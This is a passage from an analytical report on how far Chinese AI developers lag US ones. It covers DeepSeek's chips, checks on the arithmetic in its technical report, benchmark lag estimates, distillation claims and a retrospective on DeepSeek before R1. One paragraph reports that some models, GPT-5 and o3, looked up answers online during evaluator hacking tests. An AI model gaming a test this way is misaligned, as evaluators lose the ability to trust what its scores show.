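If this is accurate, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-equivalents before spring 2026. That would rule out an earlier stock of 50,000 H100s, unless the company had since disposed of many chips or Liang left some out. The company could still have had 50,000 H20s. The extracts don't define "H-equivalent" or specify whether the total includes rented chips or the 16,000 from Huawei.

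DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), and Bloomberg hadn't verified it either. But a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This makes it more likely that the transcript came from a real meeting, but doesn't confirm any of its numbers. Liang was also raising money at the time, which may have influenced the figures he gave.

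Cunningham tested another claim in the transcript, that the 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. He found the four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving users. For training, he estimated that one GB300, a B-series chip, does the work of eight to ten Ascends, making the 16,000 chips equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. An analyst who also used the four-to-one ratio for training would at least double DeepSeek's apparent training capacity.

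Any count from May 2026 is also out of date. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* covers DeepSeek's second funding round, which could pay for about 200,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's cost per chip if the company spent it all on data centres. Liang reportedly said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, equivalent to roughly 100,000 to 125,000 H100s.

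A developer may have more trouble finding that many chips for sale than paying for them. Gerke reported in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek was planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's 950DT chips. One gigawatt would run about 560,000 of them, at the power per chip that Epoch assumes for Horinger's next building. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 for all its customers in 2026.

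## Testing released models and reading their technical reports

A large stock of chips or a strong research team makes a good model more likely, but only a test can show whether a developer has built one. Testing released models is therefore the closest analysts can come to checking their other sources. Anyone with enough hardware can give an open-weight model questions its developer has never seen and compare its answers with an American model's. If a company with few known chips releases a strong model, analysts have to raise their estimate of how many chips the company has or lower their estimate of how many it takes to build such a model.

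The check is weaker for closed models, because outsiders can't inspect them or tell whether the company has changed them since the last test.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's numbers

Developers often publish a technical report with an open-weight model. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 contains enough numbers for readers to check some against others.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model containing many smaller networks, only a few of which process any given token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard formula converts these numbers into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training took:

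Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For V3, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The report also gives the training time on Nvidia H800 chips.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
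|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion | 2.664 million chip-hours |
| Speed of each chip | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) | About 340 trillion FLOP per second |
| Share of the chip's peak 16-bit speed | 340 ÷ 989 | About 35% |
| Later stages | Add 119,000 hours for handling longer texts and 5,000 for post-training | 2.788 million chip-hours |
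| Cost | 2.788 million × $2 | $5.576 million |

Large training runs commonly reach about a third of peak speed, so the reported hours are plausible. Training in 300,000 hours would have been impossible, because the chips can't run that fast. But the check would miss smaller errors, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, so the same chips might have processed twice as many tokens in the same time. Outsiders can count the parameters in the downloaded files, but they must rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the tokens and hours.

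DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, though many commentators took it for the whole cost of building the model. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the later training that turned V3 into R1, and it is based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If the final run used a fifth of the computing needed to develop the model, which is the upper end of Cunningham's range, the computing alone would have cost about $28 million. Nor does the figure resolve the dispute over how many chips DeepSeek has, since 2,048 H800s could finish the main run in under two months.

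Analysts should use active rather than total parameters in the formula. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but activates as few as 8 to 16 billion per token. It is nearly as large as V3 but needs less than half as much compute per token.

The formula is of little use for most American frontier models because their developers don't publish these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 20 times as much training compute as V3, but calls the estimate "speculative".

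### How analysts measure the lag

Capability lag is normally measured backwards, from a Chinese model to the time when the best US model was about as good. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the leading US model scored no more than one point higher.

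Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged behind US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model is released. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. The first US model clearly ahead of it in Epoch's table was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. An analyst who measured the lag a month later would have found it a month longer, although K2.6 hadn't changed.

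The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, with the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It found an average lag of four months when an open model's score only had to be statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model's, and six months when it had to be strictly higher.

The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses its own tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models only two months older.

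CAISI's method, like Epoch's, comes from research on school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then converts ability into a rating, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the questions that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

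CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, which probably lengthened V4's measured lag. V4's only abstract reasoning test was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so it counted as much as the three maths tests together. V4 scored 46% on the puzzles against 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but matched or beat Opus on all three maths tests.

Two months later, the lag appeared to shrink in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2 and V4 scored very similarly on the seven tests outside cybersecurity that both took, and the July results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. GLM-5.2 was probably better at hacking tasks, but some of the two-month reduction in the lag may come from the change of tests.

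### Why a 2.7% gap means little

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players, and the 2.7% was a difference of 39 points between ratings of nearly 1,500.

Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

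Chance that the US model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

The zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the US model would still win 56% of the time, but the percentage gap between ratings would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to between 8% and 9%. The 56% win rate is easier to interpret, but it measures which answers voters liked, and voters may miss subtle errors in a proof or a program.

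Percentage estimates of the US-China AI gap from different sources don't form a trend. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Adding Stanford's earlier 2.7% to the series would make China appear to fall further behind in the spring and then recover, but the sources more likely used different scales.

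### Kimi K3 and the lag in December 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, produced the widest disagreement so far. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, who led CSET's 2021 study of military procurement, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

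K3 did lead in one area, front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it came first in Arena's ranking for this. Its 48-point lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 means it would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. But on the hardest FrontierMath problems, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

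The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag with two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an unofficial calculation of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score. The ECI covers general ability better, but the calculation combined Epoch's early results with scores that Moonshot published itself.

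The same analyst also used trend lines to estimate that Chinese developers would reach the overall level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its April 2026 release. This forward-looking estimate is longer than the backward-looking lag, and it depends on past trends continuing.

Cybersecurity tests show a similar spread. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. The comparable range in 2025 was six to ten months. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. K3 achieved the most serious kind of browser exploit in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

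| Chinese model | Measurement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, overall | 7 on average (4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's chosen tests | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 |
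| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, using an unofficial ECI | 4.4–5.3 |

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at one dangerous skill, taking full control of a program's execution. Willison (2026) quotes a test on 100 hacking tasks in which GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a similar finding from an American developer in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared. At success rates this low, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could change which model scores higher.

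Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro in October. Xinhua lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among November's releases. It reports that Qwen4-Max used 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor, but a comparison with Alibaba's previous model can't show how far Qwen4-Max is behind US models.

The best evidence for general ability therefore still comes from the summer. A lag of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026, and the Institute for Progress's October figure of six and a half months falls within that range. The lag is probably shorter for web design and some other coding tasks, and probably longer for hard mathematics, since K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath.

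### How tests mislead

A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers, or because its developer trained it on similar questions. Private tests help reveal this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The two tests cover different kinds of programming, so part of the wider gap on PortBench may be a real difference in skill.

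Some models also look up answers during a test. In an earlier review of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 finding solutions online three times and o3 once. It caught none of the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked doing so. If CAISI had missed these cases, the results would have exaggerated the American lead.

Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for K3 covered images or agents, and none covered cybersecurity or very long documents. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on 12. CAISI committed to a list of tests before it saw V4's results, so it could not pick those on which V4 did badly. The list still reflects CAISI's view of which abilities matter.

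Strong models can get similar scores on easy tests even when their abilities differ. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's maths tests, so the results are almost no use for judging which is better at difficult mathematics.

Test settings can change a model's score as much as a few months of progress. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's maths tests, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The agency also reported two scores for GLM-5.2 on the same browser-hacking test, 21% and then 24% two weeks later. For its tests of maximum ability, CAISI used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right comparison for judging what a country can build, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can do with the American models.

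Nearly everyone who publishes a result has an interest in it. CAISI describes its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to test Chinese models. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, because officials could use a long lag to show that export controls work or a short one to argue for tighter controls. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than a similarly capable OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

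Companies also have commercial interests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares when it published K3's scores. UK AISI has less at stake, and its results for GLM-5.2 on narrow hacking tasks matched CAISI's. But the two institutes work together, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

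### What distillation can explain

A test can show what a model does, but not whether its developer could have built it without American models. A model that a Chinese company trained on Claude's answers is just as useful to a customer or an army, but the company might struggle to make its next model if it lost access to Claude.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In November the House committees cited federal investigations that had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

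DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It denied deliberately training V3's base model on another model's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The reply does not cover DeepSeek's later models or Anthropic's accusation. ByteDance says it decided against distillation. The press release that CSET translated rejects the American accusations.

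Account records are good evidence that someone collected Claude's answers, but they can't show how much the answers helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace the main training run, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use much less data. DeepSeek improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples generated with R1.

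The timing of K3's release also limits how much distillation can explain. In *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, probably mostly from Fable 5, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation for K3. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have used them to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the start. It could have used older Claude models for longer.

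Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and scaling01 suggests distillation as one possible cause. There are other explanations, several of which scaling01 also gives. Catching up is easier than leading, developers may have practised for the tests in the index, and the comparison singled out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. The faster improvement is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models.

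A student model that outperforms its supposed teacher is better evidence of its developer's independent skill. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, which Zhipu had allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, outperformed Opus on a private test of ten hacking scenarios. Zhipu probably could not have achieved this by copying Opus's answers alone. It could have learned from several American models, but its own training probably contributed too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Zhipu's success is that the company is very good at its work, which it has been doing since 2021.

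The evidence fits a middle position in which distillation shortens the lag, particularly in skills that developers teach late in training, but Chinese companies can build strong models without it. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how many months it saves. A sudden loss of access would be a better test. If American companies blocked most of the fraudulent accounts and the lag grew over the next two or three Chinese releases, that would suggest the Chinese companies depend on distillation, provided the chip supply hadn't changed at the same time.

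## What public records showed about DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek's papers and models, and two interviews with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contained several signs that the company was about to become famous, while patent rankings, register counts and military tenders contained none. An outsider who studied the papers, models and interviews together on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before DeepSeek released R1, could have written a useful assessment of the company but could not have predicted the shock that followed.

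The reconstruction has to leave out everything published later, and dates are easy to get wrong. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* places Liang's second interview in November 2024, but that is when the English translation came out. The Chinese original appeared on 17 July. Mok dates DeepSeek-V2 to June 2024, a month late. In the table, the release dates of the early models come from *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), an anonymous essay on a discussion forum. The dates of the 2021 press report and the Financial Times profile come from the references in *High Flyer*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki copied from Wikipedia.

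| Date | What became public | Language | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2021 | Press report on the second computing cluster of High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund | Chinese | Probably High-Flyer |
| 23 May 2023 | Liang's first long interview | Chinese | Liang and High-Flyer |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Models for code, general text, mathematics and images | English | DeepSeek, but outsiders could test the models |
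| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 and its technical report | English | DeepSeek, but outsiders could test the model |
| 15–22 May 2024 | Price cuts by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek | Chinese and English | The four companies |
| 9 June 2024 | Financial Times profile of High-Flyer | English | High-Flyer staff and outside researchers |
| 17 July 2024 | Liang's second long interview | Chinese | Liang |
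| August 2024 | Paper on the cluster of 10,000 A100 chips | English | DeepSeek |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model | Chinese and English | DeepSeek, but anyone could try it online |
| Late November 2024 | Translation of the second interview | English | Liang |

This section omits DeepSeek's entry in the CAC's register because its date is uncertain. ChinaTalk's translation of the first interview came too late, on 9 December 2024 according to its archive, more than 18 months after the original.

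### Chips, papers and prices

High-Flyer bought its chips before most Western analysts had heard of the company. Liang told 暗涌Waves that it had 100 graphics cards in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and later 10,000. He said trading alone would have required only a few. The article cited another Chinese outlet's estimate that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs.

DeepSeek described the largest cluster in its August 2024 paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), which lists 52 authors, including Liang. The cluster had about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each. Each server delivered 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard design for 60% of the price. The company had built the cluster in 2021 for smaller models and later added faster links between the chips to handle language models. The paper also proposed a new network for training mixture-of-experts models, a clue to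 what DeepSeek wanted to build next.

An analyst could have combined this paper with the V2 report to estimate what the cluster could do. V2 had 236 billion parameters, with 21 billion active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion operations per second on each A100 for basic matrix arithmetic. The table assumes that a training run achieves a third of that speed.

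| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for V2 | 6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion | About 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cluster's output per day | 10,000 chips × 73 trillion × 86,400 seconds | About 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Time to train V2 | V2's compute ÷ daily output | About 16 days |
| Largest model in 60 days | 60 × daily output | About 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Time to match GPT-4's compute | 20 × V2's compute ÷ daily output | About 11 months |

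The factor of 20 in the last row comes from *OpenAI Is Doomed* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), which SemiAnalysis published the day after V2 came out. The one-third assumption may be generous for a cluster whose network suited smaller models. DeepSeek also had an undisclosed number of newer H800 chips.

The chips that DeepSeek admitted to owning could therefore have trained a model with nearly four times V2's compute in two months. Having only that many chips would have been a serious obstacle only if matching GPT-4 required about as much compute as OpenAI had used. V2 was evidence that it required less, because Patel and Nishball judged that V2 performed not far below GPT-4.

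They also checked whether DeepSeek's very low price was a subsidy. DeepSeek reported that a server with eight H800s could generate 50,000 tokens a second. At $0.28 per million tokens, that would bring in $50.40 an hour, while the server cost about $15 an hour in China. DeepSeek could therefore cover that cost at about 30% of the server's maximum output. Engineers could examine the downloaded model to see whether the reported speed was plausible.

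Other Chinese companies soon cut their prices. According to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, ByteDance set its price at 0.8 yuan per million tokens on 15 May, just below the 1 yuan DeepSeek charged for input. Alibaba then cut one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two models free. Liang said ByteDance set off the other cuts by matching DeepSeek's price. The timing fits his account, although ByteDance might have priced its new model low anyway. The price cuts are better evidence that rivals took DeepSeek seriously than that its model was the best.

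### The interviews and the November preview

Liang's interviews were most useful for predicting what DeepSeek would do with its resources. In May 2023 he said it would work on general AI rather than applications and would share most of its training results publicly. By December 2024 an analyst could check this against more than a year of papers and open-weight models. The forum essay includes a similar check. In the paper on its first general language model, DeepSeek had promised work on code, mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, and it had delivered all three by the following summer.

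The V2 report stated that DeepSeek aimed to match GPT-4 in its "upcoming release". This goal was more credible because DeepSeek had met its earlier goals more consistently than most companies.

In July 2024 Liang told 暗涌Waves that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing as the world's best to get the same result, with one doubling due to weaker model designs and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data. Mok later described this as DeepSeek acknowledging a fourfold disadvantage in its own computing power. But Liang was comparing China's efficiency with the world's best, so his figure can't be used to estimate how many chips DeepSeek had.

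The interviews did not cover the fund's difficulties. The Financial Times reported that High-Flyer's returns had fallen behind the Chinese stock market after Beijing restricted quantitative trading in February 2024. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only funder, so an analyst had reason to worry about DeepSeek's finances even though Liang did not seem worried.

On 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) announced R1-Lite-Preview and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. In *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user tried both models on school competition problems and found them equally good, but found DeepSeek's model worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. These informal tests made it less likely that DeepSeek had simply trained its model on the published test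 questions, but suggested that the model's strength was narrow.

### When four reports are one source

By December 2024, the claim that High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s appeared in both interviews, in the August paper and in ChinaTalk's introduction to its translation. The company was the original source for all four. The Financial Times' figures for the cost of the clusters came from a High-Flyer manager, so they were not independent either.

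Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the cluster is as large as High-Flyer says, and that the company is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The company's statement raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Four independent sources of the same quality would raise them to 81 to 4, or 95%. If the other three merely repeat the company's statement, the probability should stay at 43%.

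The August paper was somewhat more credible because it added details that would be hard to invent, such as the network layout and records of hardware failures. But it was still the company's own account, and a satellite image or a supplier's sales record would have been better confirmation.

The rival claim about DeepSeek's chips had the same weakness. Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, and a LessWrong user repeated this as 50,000 H100s. In January, Scale AI's chief executive also claimed 50,000 H100s, but Baptista noted that the executive offered no evidence. The executive may have had his own source, but analysts who didn't know what it was should not have treated his claim as confirmation of Patel's.

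### An assessment for 1 December 2024

A good assessment states how likely something is and, separately, how much confidence the evidence deserves. A 75% estimate can rest on excellent evidence or on almost none, and readers should expect it to change quickly when there is little evidence behind it. The evidence in December 2024 supported roughly the following assessment.

| Question | Central estimate | Range | Confidence |
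|---|---|---|---|
| How far will DeepSeek's best general model be behind the best US models in mid-2025? | 8 months | 3–14 months | Moderate |
| Will DeepSeek release an open-weight model that reasons about as well as o1-preview by 1 June 2025? | 75% likely | 60–90% | Moderate |
| How much computing power does DeepSeek have? | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3,000–50,000 | Low |

Anyone choosing these numbers now knows the outcome, so they need reasons that would have made sense at the time. The eight months is halfway between two observations: R1-Lite-Preview had matched an American model on mathematics after about two months, and V2 had come close to GPT-4 in general ability after 14 months. The 75% is based on DeepSeek's habit of publishing its models and its promise to do so again. It is no higher because DeepSeek was withholding an updated version of V2, as the forum essay had reported.

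The low end of the range for computing power is the 10,000 A100s, equivalent to about 3,200 H100s. The high end is Patel's guess, assuming all the chips were H100s. The central estimate is near the middle on a logarithmic scale because there was no good reason to favour either end.

Several kinds of evidence would have changed the assessment:

- Poor results on private reasoning tests would have lengthened the expected lag.
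- Heavy losses at High-Flyer, or the departure of several core authors, would have reduced the chance of a release by June.
- A larger base model with good results on tests that DeepSeek hadn't chosen would have shortened the lag.
- Invoices or customs records for H800s would have narrowed the range for computing power.

### What happened next

The larger base model, V3, arrived within the month. In Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, an early user reports that the model's files appeared online before DeepSeek had announced anything, and that it had already taken second place on a programming leaderboard. *What Is the DeepSeek Effect* (Liu, 2025) dates the official release to 26 December. Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the older A100 cluster could have completed within two months, although DeepSeek used H800s.

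DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *On DeepSeek's r1* called it the first serious challenge to OpenAI's o1, though still slightly weaker. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

The assessment would have done well on capability. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* pointed out that V3 beat GPT-4o, but that GPT-4o dated from May 2024 and was seven months older. R1 came four months after o1-preview. Liang's leaked remarks of 2026, if accurate, would put DeepSeek's computing power in the lower half of the range. One successful forecast is weak evidence for the method, especially one reconstructed afterwards.

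The assessment would not have predicted the fall in share prices. V3's report, which gave the widely quoted training cost, had been public for a month by then. To forecast the fall, an analyst would have had to know what investors believed about American companies' spending as well as what DeepSeek could build.

### Who had noticed DeepSeek

Specialists had been writing about DeepSeek for months before January 2025. Patel and Nishball concluded on 7 May 2024 that Chinese companies were now competitive. The consultant Angelo Calvello, writing in Institutional Investor, lists a Bloomberg column and comments in the Financial Times from mid-2024, and posts by programmers who used DeepSeek's models. ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" in late November.

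General news coverage was much weaker. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024), a Reuters report from 21 May, covered the price war without mentioning DeepSeek, as did *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024), published in Fortune a day later. The headline of The Star's *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) credited Alibaba with starting the war, while an AI-generated note on Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) credited ByteDance. None of these articles reported that DeepSeek, a hedge fund's small subsidiary, had cut its price first.

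Some US officials also knew of the company. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites reports that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. Even so, senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The intelligence agencies may have written warnings that remain classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies missed DeepSeek or officials ignored their warnings.

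### Three explanations for the surprise

Anyone could download V2 and test DeepSeek's general ability seven months before the assessment date. The evidence needed to assess V3's cost or R1 itself did not yet exist.

The language barrier only partly explains why DeepSeek surprised people abroad. It delayed access to the interviews, which contained the best account of Liang's aims, but DeepSeek wrote its technical reports in English, and they were more important for judging its models. Many people in China were surprised too, which is hard to explain by language. ChinaTalk reported in January 2025 that the country's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December. That is probably an overstatement, since in July 2024 暗涌Waves had described the company as the catalyst for the price war.

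The Cipher Brief argues that analysts could have found DeepSeek through Chinese profiles from 2023, which described its 1,950-square-metre office, or by following Hangzhou's generous AI policies. Both would have been poor signs. At ten square metres per person, the office would hold about 200 people, and hundreds of other companies could have applied for Hangzhou's subsidies. The city's entire annual budget for computing vouchers, 250 million yuan, was a quarter of what High-Flyer had spent on its second cluster.

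The third explanation is that people read the evidence but discounted it because they expected a shortage of chips to hold DeepSeek back. The clearest example is the forum essay, whose author admired DeepSeek's work and had read its papers closely, yet expected American companies' lead in computing to grow and DeepSeek to be "a blip on the radar of history". Calvello also thinks the government, technology companies and investors overestimated how much export controls would slow China.

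The LessWrong user who called DeepSeek the best Chinese research group discounted its progress for a reason unrelated to chips, arguing that R1-Lite-Preview fitted the usual view that China was six to 12 months behind. OpenAI had been working on its method since about mid-2023, and the full version of o1 was already much better than the preview. The argument was reasonable, and the lag it implied was close to the eight months in the assessment. Someone who held this view could have been roughly right about DeepSeek's models and still been astonished by the public reaction to R1.

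Different groups were probably surprised for different reasons. Investors and senior officials mostly seem to have missed evidence that was available in English, while some of the specialists who had read it expected chip limits to matter more than they did. Nobody has published a survey of what analysts believed in late 2024, so the size of each group is unknown. Dated internal forecasts from banks, technology companies or intelligence agencies would be the best evidence.

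After R1's release, people drew opposite conclusions about DeepSeek's chips from the same evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction*, Rush Doshi describes one group that believed DeepSeek had a secret supply and that export controls still worked, and another that thought DeepSeek had evaded the controls or innovated around them. A better count of DeepSeek's chips would have helped settle this, but the chip count was the weakest part of the public record before and after R1.

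### The same signs at other companies

Signs of success are easy to find at a company that has already succeeded, so a fairer test is to look for the same signs at other developers that looked promising on 1 December 2024. One such developer was 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China.

| Sign | DeepSeek | Alibaba | 01.AI | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supply of chips | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
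| Very low prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning model that outsiders could test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New model design that impressed foreign specialists | Yes | No | No | No |

Low prices did not help distinguish among the four. A large chip supply was little better as a guide, since Baidu had one and is not among today's leading developers. 01.AI had strong open models and low prices, but Lee said in January 2025 that it would stop training the largest models.

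Alibaba is the hardest case because an analyst choosing one company to watch could sensibly have chosen it. Its Qwen team released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in late November 2024, about a week after DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview. Outsiders could download Alibaba's model immediately, whereas DeepSeek had only promised to release its weights. Alibaba also had far more money. It did become a leading developer, but it caused no shock comparable to DeepSeek's in January 2025.

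Only the new model design separated DeepSeek from the other three. Patel and Nishball had singled out the design in May 2024, so counting it as a sign doesn't rely on hindsight, but giving it more weight than the other four signs would. DeepSeek's unusual owner, High-Flyer, didn't set it apart, because Liu reports that High-Flyer was not the only quantitative fund developing AI models. The public record justified putting DeepSeek on a short list with Alibaba, and an analyst who had done so would have known to test V3 on the day its files appeared.

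## What public sources cannot show

Closer reading of public sources would have helped analysts understand DeepSeek, because the company had already published its papers and models. It can't make up for lost access when a database closes to foreigners, or for missing evidence when a company doesn't release its best model.

### Databases that closed

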